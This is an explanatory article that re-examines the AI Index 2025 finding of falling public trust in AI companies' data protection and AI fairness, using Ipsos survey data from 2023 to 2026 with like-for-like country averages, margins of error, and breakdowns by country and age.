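# Public trust in companies' data protection and in AI's fairness: the AI Index 2025 finding

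## What was asked, of whom, and what the AI Index reported

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Much of it reprints data that other organisations have gathered. Its chapter on public opinion takes its worldwide figures from Ipsos, a market research and polling company that began in France in 1975 and now works in about 90 countries. Ipsos runs a yearly survey of attitudes to AI in some thirty countries. The survey now goes by the name AI Monitor, though the 2023 edition bore the title *Global Views on A.I.*

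In April 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) used two waves (yearly rounds) of that survey to report that trust in AI had slipped. According to the third of the ten highlights that open the chapter, skepticism about the "ethical conduct of AI companies" was growing and "trust in the fairness of AI is declining". The only numerical evidence in the highlight is that, worldwide, 47% of people in 2024 were confident in AI companies' protection of personal data, down from 50% in 2023. The highlight gives no figure for fairness, only the remark that fewer people than a year earlier believed AI systems to be "unbiased and free from discrimination". The chapter's first chart shows agreement with that view dropping from 56% to 54%.

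The finding consists of falls of 3 and 2 percentage points. The 3-point fall, from 50% to 47%, is a drop of 6% relative to the starting value. The chapter describes this fall once as "three percentage point" and a few pages later as "3%", but means percentage points both times.

These two results made the highlights partly because little else changed. In the same chart, the shares of people who say they understand AI, know which products use it, feel it has changed their lives, expect it to do so, or see more benefits than drawbacks all stayed within one percentage point of their 2023 values. Nervousness about AI products fell from 52% to 50%. Capstick attributed most of a small average decline in positive answers to the two trust statements.

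### The two statements and how people could answer

Ipsos presented a series of statements and asked, "How much do you agree or disagree with the following?" The 50% and 47% figures come from responses to the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data." For fairness, people agreed or disagreed that they trusted AI "to not discriminate or show bias towards any group of people." Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) and the 2024 edition use identical wording, so a rewritten question cannot explain the change.

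The first statement is about companies "that use" AI, which by 2024 could mean banks and supermarkets as well as firms that build AI models. Respondents had to decide which companies to picture. Only 52% said in the 2024 survey that they knew which types of products and services use AI, so many were probably judging companies in general.

Both statements also begin with "I trust", so respondents have to disagree to express distrust. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says acquiescence, and with this wording it raises measured trust. It has less effect on the change between two years, provided the tendency held steady.

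The published "agree" figures combine two answers, shown in the 2023 charts as "% Agree (very/somewhat)". Someone who moved from the stronger answer to the weaker one between waves would therefore not change the total.

The people who did not agree are not all distrustful. Ipsos (2024) reported that 47% agreed with the data-protection statement and 41% disagreed. The remaining 12% are in a middle column that the chart doesn't label, and are very likely the "don't knows". Ipsos also left the middle column unlabelled for a question in the same survey about whether AI will change people's jobs, and the AI Index labels that column "Don't know" in its chart of the same numbers. For fairness, 54% agreed in 2024, 33% disagreed and 12% were in the middle column, which adds up to 99% because of rounding.

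Ipsos includes undecided respondents when it calculates the percentages. Without them, agreement on data protection in 2024 would be 47 out of 88, or about 53%. The undecided share ranges from 5% in Peru to 26% in Japan. Because these respondents are counted, the "agree" share can fall either because more people distrust companies or because more people are unsure. The 2023 report gives only the "agree" share for these statements, so it is unclear which happened between 2023 and 2024. A rise in the share who disagreed would better support a headline about growing skepticism, but the 41% who disagreed in 2024 can't be compared with a 2023 figure.

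### Two waves, not three

The AI Index chart is labeled 2022–24 and shows three bars for most statements, but only two for those on data protection and fairness, because Ipsos did not include them in the earliest wave. The Index dates that wave to 2022, when the results were published, although the interviews took place in November and December 2021. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the eight statements that Ipsos put to 19,504 adults in 28 countries in that wave. Only one concerns trust: "I trust companies that use artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies."

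In Ipsos's first wave, in 2021, 50% of respondents agreed with that older statement, and in 2023, 52% did. Among the 24 countries that took part in both waves, agreement rose by 3 points on average. The 2024 report omits the statement and has a new item on whether respondents trust *people* not to discriminate (45% did). The two statements that the AI Index highlights start in 2023, so no trust statement covers all three waves.

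The previous year's edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), had already charted the starting values of 50% and 56%, also without 2022 figures for comparison. The later waves are needed to tell whether the difference between two readings about eleven months apart is part of a longer decline or 2023 just happened to be a high year.

### The people in the samples

The two waves resemble each other closely in design.

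| | 2023 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Interview dates | 26 May – 9 June 2023 | 19 April – 3 May 2024 |
| Interviews | 22,816 | 23,685 |
| Countries | 31 | 32 |
| Countries with about 1,000 interviews | 11 | 12 |
| Countries with about 500 interviews | 19 | 19 |
| India | about 2,200 | about 2,200 |
| Data protection: agree / disagree | 50% / not given | 47% / 41% |
| Fairness: agree / disagree | 56% / not given | 54% / 33% |

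Thirty countries took part both times. Romania dropped out after 2023, and mainland China and Switzerland joined, so the 50% and 47% figures are averages over slightly different sets of countries.

The larger samples come mostly from big, rich countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan, along with Brazil and, from 2024, China. Countries with about 500 interviews include Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea and Sweden. As far as the published methods show, Ipsos drew a new sample each year rather than following the same people, so the figures describe populations and cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

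Ipsos conducted the interviews online, on its Global Advisor platform, everywhere except India. *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023), Ipsos' press release for the 2023 wave, reports that in India interviewers spoke to about 1,800 people face to face and about 400 more answered online. The 2024 wave repeated this arrangement, but its charts label all 23,685 respondents "online adults", which is wrong for roughly one in thirteen of them.

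Most samples cover people aged 16 to 74, but the minimum age is 18 in several countries (including Canada, Ireland, Malaysia, South Africa, Turkey and the United States), 20 in Thailand, and 21 in Indonesia and Singapore. India's sample starts at 18 and has no stated upper limit. All the other samples exclude people aged 75 and over.

Ipsos then weights the answers so that each national sample matches the demographic profile of the adult population in the latest census. If young adults make up 40% of a country's respondents but only 30% of its adults, each young respondent counts for three quarters of a person. This doesn't correct for differences that no census measures, such as how comfortable people are giving information to a company over the internet. People who answer online surveys may be more trusting about this than people who avoid them, which could well affect the results of a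 question about personal data. The Ipsos reports have no evidence on whether they are.

In 2024, Ipsos considered its samples in 18 countries representative of the general adult population under 75. Eleven of these countries are in Europe (Great Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Hungary, Sweden, Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands), and the others are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Argentina. In another 13 countries, the respondents are "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent" than the population. These countries are in Latin America (Mexico, Brazil, Colombia, Peru and Chile) and East and Southeast Asia (China, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia), along with Turkey, South Africa and Ireland. Ipsos advises reading their results as the views of the more "connected" part of society. India's sample covers a large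 part of the urban population and excludes rural areas.

The figures for 14 of the 32 countries therefore do not describe the whole population, and the 2023 results suggest the direction of the error. That year, 54% of people with higher household incomes trusted companies to protect their data, against 47% of those with lower incomes. On fairness the gap was wider, 61% against 52%. If the same pattern holds within the countries with affluent samples, their published levels of trust are too high. These countries also raise the average, since they include seven of the eight with the most agreement on data protection in 2024 (Hungary is the exception). The 2024 average of 47% is thus more doubtful than the change from 50% in 2023, because a skew present in both years largely cancels out in the comparison.

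### How 32 results become one number

The 50% and the 47% are each a "global country average", Ipsos's term for the simple mean of the individual countries' percentages. Neither is a share of all the people interviewed, let alone of all the people in the world.

Suppose there were only two countries. In the first, with 100 million inhabitants, 30% of people trust companies with their data. In the second, with 5 million, 70% do. The country average is (30 + 70) ÷ 2, or 50%. But only 33.5 million of the 105 million people in the two countries trust companies with their data, which is about 32%. Both figures are correct, but the first gives each country equal weight and the second gives each person equal weight.

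The 2024 result is an average of the 32 national percentages, with each country weighted equally. The percentages for data protection add up to 1,520, an average of 47.5%, which is consistent with the published 47% given the rounding of each national figure. India and Singapore each count for one thirty-second of the result, despite their different populations and sample sizes (2,200 interviews in India and 500 in Singapore).

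Ipsos states in its notes to both waves that the average across countries has not been adjusted to population size and "is not intended to suggest a total result". The AI Index does not repeat this warning. It introduces the figure with the word "Globally", and its appendix leaves out the survey's methodology "for the sake of brevity" and refers readers to Ipsos. An accurate paraphrase would be that in the average surveyed country, 47% of the adults in the sample agreed. No survey in this series covers most of Africa or the Middle East, so even an average weighted by population would not represent the whole world.

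### The stated precision

Ipsos reports a "credibility interval", its own estimate of how precise an online poll of this kind is, of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. It uses this instead of a margin of error calculated for a random sample, because that calculation requires every member of the population to have had a known probability of selection, and online samples of this kind do not meet that condition.

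For a random sample with opinion evenly divided, the standard margin of error at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people. This gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 4.4 for 500, slightly less than the margins Ipsos uses. If 45% agree in a country with 500 interviews, the interval runs from 40% to 50%. A 3-point shift in any single country is therefore too small to distinguish from noise.

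The average of some thirty countries is steadier than the figure for any one of them, because errors that are too high in one country and too low in another partly cancel. Ipsos does not say how much steadier, as it gives intervals only for national samples. Intervals of this kind also don't cover the error that comes from who is online and willing to answer, which stays the same size however many people take part.

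The AI Index links to the Asia-Pacific edition of the survey (Ipsos, 2024), which opens with Asia's enthusiasm for AI. Another edition has the same figures for both trust questions but a different introduction, in which Ipsos found "very little change in the data year-over-year" and described the 2-point drop in nervousness as "well within the margins". The fairness figure, which the AI Index presents as a decline in trust, also fell by 2 points.

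## How large the fall was and whether it continued

Part of the fall from 50% to 47% could come from the change in countries surveyed between the two waves, since this can move the country average even if nobody changes their mind. The later wave dropped Romania, where agreement on data protection was 61%, and added China (66%) and Switzerland (43%).

### The same 30 countries in both years

The remedy is a like-for-like average, which uses only the countries present in every wave compared. Ipsos published each country's result for 2023, and the 2024 edition repeats those results beside the new ones. The calculation averages the national percentages for the 30 countries that appear in both years.

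| | Data protection | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: sum for all 31 countries | 1,543 | 1,731 |
| Minus Romania | 61 | 63 |
| Sum for the 30 shared countries | 1,482 | 1,668 |
| **2023 like-for-like average** | **49.4%** | **55.6%** |
| 2024: sum for all 32 countries | 1,520 | 1,738 |
| Minus China and Switzerland | 66 + 43 | 76 + 43 |
| Sum for the 30 shared countries | 1,411 | 1,619 |
| **2024 like-for-like average** | **47.0%** | **54.0%** |
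| **Change in points** | **−2.4** | **−1.6** |

Trust in companies' data protection therefore fell by about 2.4 points, and trust in AI's fairness by about 1.6. Both falls are slightly smaller than the published 3 and 2, but the change of countries doesn't explain the difference. With Romania, China and Switzerland included, the average for data protection fell from 49.8% to 47.5%, or 2.3 points. The published fall is 3 points because 49.8 was rounded up to 50 and the 2024 average, which must have been just under 47.5, was rounded down to 47.

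These calculations use national figures rounded to whole numbers, so each figure may be off by up to half a point. Across 30 countries most of those errors cancel, and they would rarely shift the calculated change by more than 0.15 points, which is too little to matter here.

### How much of the fall could be chance

Ipsos's credibility intervals for the national samples give an approximate margin for the average, assuming they are 95% margins. The reports don't give a level, but 95% is the default in palewi.re's *ipsos-credibility-interval*, a small Python tool that applies Ipsos's method.

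If the errors in different countries are independent, the margin for their average is the square root of the sum of the squared national margins, divided by the number of countries:

- Eleven of the 30 countries have about 1,000 interviews and a margin of 3.5 points, which contributes 11 × 3.5², or about 135.
- Eighteen have about 500 interviews and a margin of 5 points, which contributes 18 × 5², or 450.
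- India has about 2,200 interviews. Scaling down the margin for 1,000 gives about 2.4 points, which contributes a little under 6.
- The total is about 590. Its square root is 24.3, and dividing by 30 gives 0.81 points.

That is the margin for one year's average. A change between two years includes the sampling error of both, so its margin is larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.1 points either way. The fall on data protection is therefore between 1.2 and 3.5 points, and the fall on fairness between 0.5 and 2.8. Neither range includes zero, so chance in who was sampled is unlikely to explain falls of this size across 30 countries.

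The margin of error is wider when calculated from the spread of the national results. Sampling error alone would give the 30 national changes on data protection a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The actual figure is 4.2, so something else also differed between countries, perhaps opinion itself or the way Ipsos found its respondents. This wider spread gives a margin of about 1.6 points (4.2 ÷ √30, times 2.05 for a 95% range with 30 observations), which puts the fall on data protection between 0.8 and 3.9 points. The range for fairness is 0.1 to 3.2 points, which only just excludes zero.

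Neither calculation accounts for errors that shift every country in the same direction. Ipsos draws its online respondents from panels of people who have agreed to take surveys, and the make-up of those panels can change from year to year. If new members joined in many countries between the two waves, through a different website or for a different reward, and were warier about their data, agreement would drop in all those countries and averaging would not remove the error. If the effect were one point, the true fall would be 1.4 points rather than 2.4, but the calculated margin would be the same. Neither edition has information on whether the panels changed in this way.

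The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for pollsters in the United States, warns in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that credibility intervals depend on assumptions that "may be difficult to validate" and that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error. The 1.1 and 1.6 points are best read as lower limits on the uncertainty.

### "Very little change"

Ipsos treated 2024 as a year of little change, not of falling trust. It titled its introduction "A peak or plateau?" and offered two explanations. Attitudes might have peaked as people got used to AI, or they might have paused before worry or wonder rose again as the tools spread into schools, workplaces and entertainment. Its summary of the data protection results does not mention that the average had been 50% a year earlier.

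The same like-for-like method, applied to all nine statements that Ipsos put to people in both years, shows how far that reading holds.

| Statement | Published 2023 | Published 2024 | Like-for-like change, 30 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has changed my daily life | 49% | 50% | +0.9 |
| AI will change my daily life | 66% | 66% | +0.8 |
| I have a good understanding of AI | 67% | 67% | +0.7 |
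| I know which products use AI | 51% | 52% | +0.6 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 54% | 55% | +0.5 |
| AI products make me nervous | 52% | 50% | −0.9 |
| AI products make me excited | 54% | 53% | −1.6 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 56% | 54% | −1.6 |
| I trust companies using AI to protect my data | 50% | 47% | −2.4 |

"Very little change" is a fair description of six of the nine, because they moved by less than the 1.1-point margin. Nervousness is one of the six. Its published drop was 2 points, but more than half of that disappears when China, where only 34% were nervous, is excluded from the average.

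Data protection is the clearest exception, with the largest change of the nine. The fairness result stands out less than it does in the AI Index, because excitement about AI products fell by just as much. This isn't apparent from the published figures because 80% of Chinese respondents said they were excited, which raised the 2024 average.

Picking out the biggest changes after seeing the results also carries some risk of mistaking sampling noise for a real change. With noise alone, a change as large as the one in fairness would appear in about one comparison in 190. Across nine statements, the chance of at least one change that large is about one in twenty. The chance of at least one as large as the change in data protection is still below one in a thousand.

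Agreement rose for five statements in the table, which also slightly eases the worry about panels. If the 2024 respondents had simply been less inclined to agree with survey statements, agreement should have fallen for all of them. The panels could still have changed in a way that affected trust in particular.

### The 2025 and 2026 waves

Ipsos (2025) asked about both statements again in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, this time without China and New Zealand. The published averages were 48% for trust in companies' data protection and 54% for trust in AI's fairness. In the 2026 edition of the AI Monitor, they were 47% and 55%.

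The published figures for data protection are, in order, 50%, 47%, 48% and 47%, but the rise to 48% in 2025 is another product of rounding. The national figures for 2025 average 47.5% across 30 countries, the same as in 2024. Ipsos, working from unrounded data, published the average as 47% for 2024 and 48% for 2025.

Comparing all four years again requires using the same countries throughout, so the like-for-like rows below use 28 that Ipsos surveyed online in every wave. They leave out India, where most interviews up to 2025 were face to face.

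| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection, published | 50% | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| Data protection, like-for-like | 49.1% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| Fairness, published | 56% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Fairness, like-for-like | 55.6% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% |

With India added back, the data-protection averages for the first three years are 49.7%, 47.3% and 47.7%. These are higher than the averages without India, but they still show a clear drop in the second year and almost no change in the third.

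Trust in companies' data protection fell by about 2.3 points from 2023 to 2024, stayed at that level in 2025 and fell by roughly another point in 2026. For 28 countries, the margin of error on a change between two waves is about 1.2 points, provided the 2026 samples were about as large as the earlier ones. The latest fall is about that size, so it could be the start of a further decline or noise. The total fall since 2023, about 3.2 points, is well outside the margin.

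Trust in AI's fairness seems to have fallen once rather than kept falling. The three later averages are within half a point of each other, and the 2026 average is 1.3 points below the 2023 average, barely more than the margin.

The 2024 reading was not unusually low, since the next two were close to it or below it. For a steadier comparison, the average of the three later years was 46.6% for data protection, down from 49.1% in 2023, and 54.1% for fairness, down from 55.6%. Both falls are larger than the margin of error of about 1 point, and the fall for data protection is well above it.

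Later waves cannot show whether the 2023 results were unusually high. Both falls are measured from 2023, the first year with data for either statement. If something peculiar to that year's respondents raised their answers, every later year would look like a decline, and the flat results after 2024 would be expected.

### Why the published 2026 average is higher

The published 2026 average of 47% is about a point above the like-for-like 45.9% because it includes India and China, which are not among the 28 countries compared.

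Earlier scores show how large the effect can be. On data protection, China scored 66% in 2024 and India 66% in 2025. Adding two countries at that level to 28 that average 45.9% gives (28 × 45.9 + 2 × 66) ÷ 30, or 47.2%. This raises the average by 1.3 points, more than half the size of the original fall. On fairness, where China scored 76% and India 67%, the same calculation raises the average from 54.3% to 55.4%. Both results round to the averages that Ipsos published.

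China's absence in 2025 had the opposite effect and led to two different fairness figures for that year. Ipsos published 54%, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which had unpublished Chinese data from Ipsos, gives 55%. Comparing 54% for 2024 from one report with 55% for 2025 from the other would suggest a small recovery that the like-for-like figures do not support.

### Growing disagreement

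Ipsos's figures for disagreement start in 2024. All 30 countries in the 2025 survey also took part in 2024, so the two years can be compared directly.

On fairness, average agreement in these countries hardly changed, from 54.0% to 54.1%, but disagreement rose from 33.6% to 35.2% as the undecided group shrank. That 1.6-point rise is as large as the fall in agreement the year before, and the figure most people quote does not show it. On data protection, agreement rose by 0.3 points and disagreement by 0.7, both within the margin of error.

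Open distrust of AI's fairness therefore grew in a year when the headline number stood still.

### What the survey cannot explain

These results do not show why trust fell, because Ipsos asked people how far they agreed with each statement but not why. About ten months passed between the end of interviewing in June 2023 and the start of the next round in April 2024. A data breach, a lawsuit, a new chatbot or an election campaign during that time could each be suggested as the cause, and the survey data cannot distinguish between them. There may also have been several causes, and they may have differed between countries such as Brazil and Japan.

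Capstick of the AI Index suggested that "positive user experiences" lay behind the improvement in Irish attitudes in 2024, based on Ireland having the largest increase in people saying that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives. But people could agree with that statement whether the change was welcome or unwelcome. In the same wave, 67% of Irish respondents said AI products made them nervous, the highest share in any country.

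In 2025 Ipsos added questions meant to explain why attitudes differ so much between countries. It found that in many of the countries where people are most excited about AI, they also trust their government to regulate it, and that people in the most positive countries tend to expect economic gains from AI. It concluded that median age did not account for the differences. These comparisons between countries at one moment may help explain why trust is higher in Indonesia than in Canada, but they do not address why trust fell within the same countries from one year to the next.

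The fall may not have much to do with AI. People may have become warier of what all companies do with their data, which would also lower agreement with a statement about companies that use AI. The older statement comparing companies that use AI with other companies could have helped to separate the two explanations, most usefully in 2024, but Ipsos dropped it that year.

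## Differences between countries and age groups

In 2024, 68% of respondents in Thailand trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, but only 28% in Canada and 27% in Japan did. The gap between the top and bottom countries was 41 percentage points, about seventeen times the like-for-like fall in the average since 2023. Answers on fairness varied about as much, from 76% agreement in China and Mexico to 33% in Sweden. The table also includes the results from Ipsos (2026).

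| | Data protection 2024 | Data protection 2026 | Fairness 2024 | Fairness 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 68% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| China | 66% | 73% | 76% | 80% |
| Indonesia | 66% | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Hungary | 64% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Mexico | 64% | 53% | 76% | 70% |
| Italy | 58% | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Brazil | 45% | 43% | 56% | 57% |
| South Korea | 37% | 36% | 51% | 52% |
| France | 35% | 26% | 41% | 37% |
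| Sweden | 35% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| United States | 33% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Canada | 28% | 27% | 41% | 36% |
| Japan | 27% | 30% | 38% | 42% |

Trust in companies' data protection broadly follows the divide Ipsos described in its release for the 2023 wave, between enthusiastic emerging markets and wary high-income countries. In 2024, trust averaged 60.5% in the four Southeast Asian countries, 51.7% in the six Latin American countries, 45.5% in the ten continental European countries, and 35.8% in the six mainly English-speaking countries of Europe, North America and the Pacific.

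There are many exceptions, though. Japan is near the bottom on both questions, and South Korea is low on data protection even though 73% of South Koreans were excited about AI products in 2024. Hungary and Italy were well above the rest of Europe, and Singapore (56%) is rich and fairly trusting. Latin America is split, with Mexico and Peru above 60% in 2024 and Chile, Brazil and Argentina between 43% and 46%. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) groups Asia and Latin America together as the more positive regions, but that summary is about excitement and perceived benefits and fits trust less well.

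Which countries rank lowest also depends on how one treats undecided respondents. Capstick wrote in the AI Index that privacy concerns appeared strongest in Japan and Canada, the two countries where the smallest shares of people agreed with the data protection statement. But an unusually high 26% of Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The 48% who disagreed were a smaller share than in seven other countries, including Canada (58%), Australia (57%) and South Korea (56%). Capstick also wrote that concern about discrimination was highest in Sweden and Belgium, but a larger share disagreed with the fairness statement in the Netherlands (50%) than in Belgium (45%).

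### Where the 2023–24 fall came from

Trust in data protection fell in 22 of the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years and rose in 8. If trust had been equally likely to rise or fall in each country, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in sixty.

Most of the falls were small, but Turkey and Brazil each dropped 11 points, Poland 10 and Malaysia 9. The 30 national changes add up to −71 points, an average fall of 2.4, and these four countries account for 41 of those points, or 58%. The other 26 countries fell by about 1.2 points on average, roughly the margin of error for that many countries.

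Trust also declined outside those four places, though the typical country lost much less. Removing only the largest falls from any set of numbers makes the remaining decline look smaller. If the four largest rises (Hungary, South Africa, Ireland and France) are removed as well, trust in the remaining 22 countries fell by 2.0 points on average. The median change across all 30 countries was also −2 points.

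A change in a single country has to be large to be distinguishable from sampling error. With the same factor of √2 as for the average, the margin of error on a change is about 7 points for a country with 500 interviews each year (5 × 1.41) and about 5 points for one with 1,000 (3.5 × 1.41). The four largest falls exceed this margin, as do the 6-point falls in Australia and Canada, which have the bigger samples. Japan's 5-point fall is close to the margin, as is India's 4-point fall, because India's sample of 2,200 lowers its margin to about 3.3 points.

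Six countries had falls larger than the 95% margin of error, but none of the eight rises was that large. Across 30 countries, chance alone would push one or two changes past the margin, in either direction, so six falls are more than chance would normally produce.

In Poland, some of the movement may have been towards uncertainty rather than distrust. In 2024, 21% of Poles were undecided, the second-highest share after Japan's, and more Poles still trusted companies with their data (45%) than didn't (33%). This explanation can't be checked without the undecided share for 2023.

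The fairness results follow a similar pattern. Trust in AI's fairness fell in nineteen countries, rose in ten and stayed at 33% in Sweden. It fell by 10 points each in Thailand and Brazil and by 8 in Indonesia, which together make up 28 of the net 49 points lost. Brazil is the only country with a drop of 10 points or more on both questions.

### The same countries up to 2026

Some of the large movements lasted and some did not.

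| Trust in data protection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 56% | 45% | 47% | 43% | −13 |
| Mexico | 66% | 64% | 59% | 53% | −13 |
| Turkey | 57% | 46% | 46% | 45% | −12 |
| Indonesia | 68% | 66% | 72% | 58% | −10 |
| Poland | 55% | 45% | 51% | 46% | −9 |
| Malaysia | 61% | 52% | 62% | 60% | −1 |
| United States | 32% | 33% | 33% | 34% | +2 |
| Ireland | 38% | 42% | 39% | 46% | +8 |

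Malaysia's 52% in 2024 looks like an outlier, given 61%, 62% and 60% in the other years. Its 9-point fall lowered the 30-country average by 0.3 points, but its figure then recovered. Turkey and Brazil dropped once and stayed down. Poland partly recovered in 2025 and then lost most of the gain.

Mexico's decline is easy to miss in yearly comparisons because each drop (2, 5 and 6 points) was within the 7-point margin of error for samples of 500, but the total of 13 points is far outside it. Indonesia rose to 72% in 2025, then fell 14 points to 58%, the largest one-year change in any country with comparable data. The 72% may have been high by chance, but 58% is still 10 points below Indonesia's starting level.

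Brazil, Mexico, Turkey, Indonesia and Poland together account for 57 of the net 90 points that the 28 comparable countries lost between 2023 and 2026, if the 2026 samples are the usual size. All five were above the average in 2023. Canada (−7) and France (−6) were already well below the average and also fell by more than their margins of error, while Great Britain's fall (−5) was about equal to its margin. Ireland was the only country to rise by more than its margin.

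Agreement in the United States rose only from 32% to 34% over four waves, so the country is a poor example of falling trust in this survey. Disagreement rose from 52% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, slightly more than noise would explain, and was 56% in 2026. Most of the undecided Americans who made up their minds seem to have become distrustful.

### Age groups

Trust in companies' data protection fell between 2023 and 2024, mainly among the youngest adults. Ipsos broke the answers down by generation, from Gen Z (born from the late 1990s onwards) to baby boomers (born in the two decades after the Second World War).

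| Trust in data protection | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 55% | 49% | −6 |
| Millennials | 53% | 51% | −2 |
| Gen X | 47% | 46% | −1 |
| Baby boomers | 42% | 43% | +1 |

Ipsos gives no sample sizes for the generations. If Gen Z made up a fifth of each national sample, the margin of error on its change would be about 2.6 points, so a 6-point fall is very unlikely to be noise. On the same assumption, Gen Z alone would account for 1.2 points of the overall fall, or about half.

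The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 13 points to 6, and Gen Z, previously the most trusting generation, fell slightly below millennials. In 2023, Ipsos reported that trust in AI was generally much higher among people under 40. A year later, that description still held for the data-protection results, but less strongly.

Young people are still the age group most excited about AI, and also the most nervous about it. In 2026, 56% of people under 35 were excited about AI products and 52% were nervous, according to Ipsos. They also use AI more. In the same age group, 40% reported that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, against 13% of people aged 50 to 74. One possible explanation for the fall in Gen Z's trust in data protection is that heavier users had more reason to think about what happens to the things they type into a chatbot. The survey has no question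 that could test this, and the 2025 edition doesn't break the data-protection answers down by age, so it is unclear whether the drop lasted.

Trust varies much less by age than by country. In 2024, the most and least trusting generations were 8 points apart, compared with 41 points for the most and least trusting countries.

### Trust in AI compared with trust in people

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 54% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted people not to. Neither average changed in 2025.

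In 29 of the 32 countries in 2024, more respondents trusted AI than trusted people. The shares were equal in India and Switzerland, and only Ireland had more respondents who trusted people (47%) than AI (42%). The gaps were widest in Latin America. In Argentina, 60% trusted AI and 34% trusted people, and in Brazil the shares were 56% and 32%. Swedes trusted AI the least, but even fewer of them (20%) trusted people. The national gaps average 9 points, although one Ipsos chart gives the average as 6.

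Ipsos summarised this as "Humans are viewed as more likely to discriminate than AI", which goes further than the survey did. People responded to each statement separately and were not asked to compare the two, so someone who disagreed with both expressed no view on which was worse. In eight of the 29 countries, the gap was also 3 points or less, too small to support much of a conclusion. Ipsos's results show that by 2025 Italy and Singapore had joined Ireland in trusting people slightly more than AI, by 2 points and 1 point respectively.

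Respondents were more willing to trust AI than other people to be impartial, which makes the drop in trust in AI's fairness from 56% to 54% look less like disillusionment with AI. Some may think a machine has no prejudices of its own, whatever it learned from human data. The age pattern loosely fits this explanation, with AI ahead by 12 points among Gen Z (59% to 47%) and by 4 points among baby boomers (45% to 41%).

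The statement about trust in people's fairness would have been more useful if the survey had also included it in 2023. If that trust had also fallen by 2 points between 2023 and 2024, the decline in trust in AI would look like part of a general decline in trust.

### Why levels are hard to compare

A respondent in Bangkok and one in Osaka can hold the same opinion but answer differently, because acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, is stronger in some cultures than in others. Acquiescence raises measured trust on both statements.

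Suppose 10% of people in one country and 30% in another agree with any statement, and 40% of everyone else in both countries trusts companies with their data. The survey would find 46% agreement in the first country (10 + 0.4 × 90) and 58% in the second (30 + 0.4 × 70). The 12-point gap would come entirely from people who agree with any statement. Their answers would distort changes over time less. If trust among everyone else fell from 40% to 30%, measured trust would fall by 9 points in the first country and 7 in the second.

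The usual remedy for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements out of habit, is to give half the sample a reversed statement, such as "I do not trust companies that use AI to protect my data". Habitual agreement then counts as trust in one half and distrust in the other, so the effect largely cancels. Ipsos did not do this, so its data contain no direct measure of acquiescence.

There are indirect signs that people in some countries are more likely to agree with survey statements in general. In 2024, 76% of Thais said AI products made them excited and 52% said the same products made them nervous. These add up to 128%, so at least 28% must have agreed with both. In Japan the two figures were 47% and 25%, so at least 28% agreed with neither. Across the 32 countries, those where the two percentages have a higher sum also tend to report more trust in data protection (a correlation of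 about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

On fairness, too, countries that scored high on trusting AI not to discriminate also scored high on trusting people not to, with a correlation of 0.8. Either a habit of agreeing or real differences in how trusting people are would produce that pattern, and the data cannot separate the two. People can also be sincerely excited and nervous about AI at once, which Ipsos believes is common.

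The tendency to agree with survey statements is unlikely to explain the whole 41-point range across countries. South Koreans were more likely than average to agree that AI products made them excited or nervous (the shares agreeing with each statement add up to 113%), yet only 37% trusted companies with their data. Hungarians were less likely to agree (the shares add up to 91%), yet 64% trusted companies. Both countries are exceptions to the regional pattern, and they stand out more after accounting for this tendency. Japan's low score is probably partly due to respondents' reluctance to commit to any answer.

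The samples also make countries hard to compare. Fourteen of them cover only the better-connected or urban part of the population, so a comparison of Thailand with Canada is partly a comparison of educated city-dwellers with the general public. Stanford HAI gave a similar warning about a different online survey, by the University of Melbourne, but noted that differences between countries in that survey remained after controlling for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, but statistical controls can't supply the opinions of rural people who weren't interviewed.

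India's results suggest how much the choice of sample can matter. Its trust in data protection was between 60% and 66% in the first three waves, when Ipsos did most of the interviews there face to face. In 2026 it was 74%, the highest of any country, and trust in AI's fairness rose from 67% to 80%. Ipsos left the earlier Indian figures blank in its 2026 tables, apparently because it had changed how it surveys the country. Indians may have become more trusting that year, but India's move to first place could equally be due to the change in who was surveyed.

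## How the figures are cited and what other surveys find

Ipsos gave respondents a statement about "companies that use artificial intelligence", which can include banks and shops. Capstick kept that meaning in the main text of the AI Index chapter, reporting less trust that "companies using AI" will protect personal data. The highlight at the front of the chapter instead describes the same result as a loss of confidence in "AI companies", which most readers would take to mean firms such as OpenAI and Google. The phrase also appears in a later passage on Brazil and Malaysia, right after a paragraph that uses the accurate wording.

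The highlight also describes growing skepticism about the "ethical conduct" of these companies. Ethical conduct could include how a company treats its staff or what it tells customers about risks, but Ipsos asked only whether companies would protect personal data. The fairness statement doesn't mention companies. Someone who thinks AI picks up prejudice from its training data could disagree with the statement and still think well of the firms that build AI.

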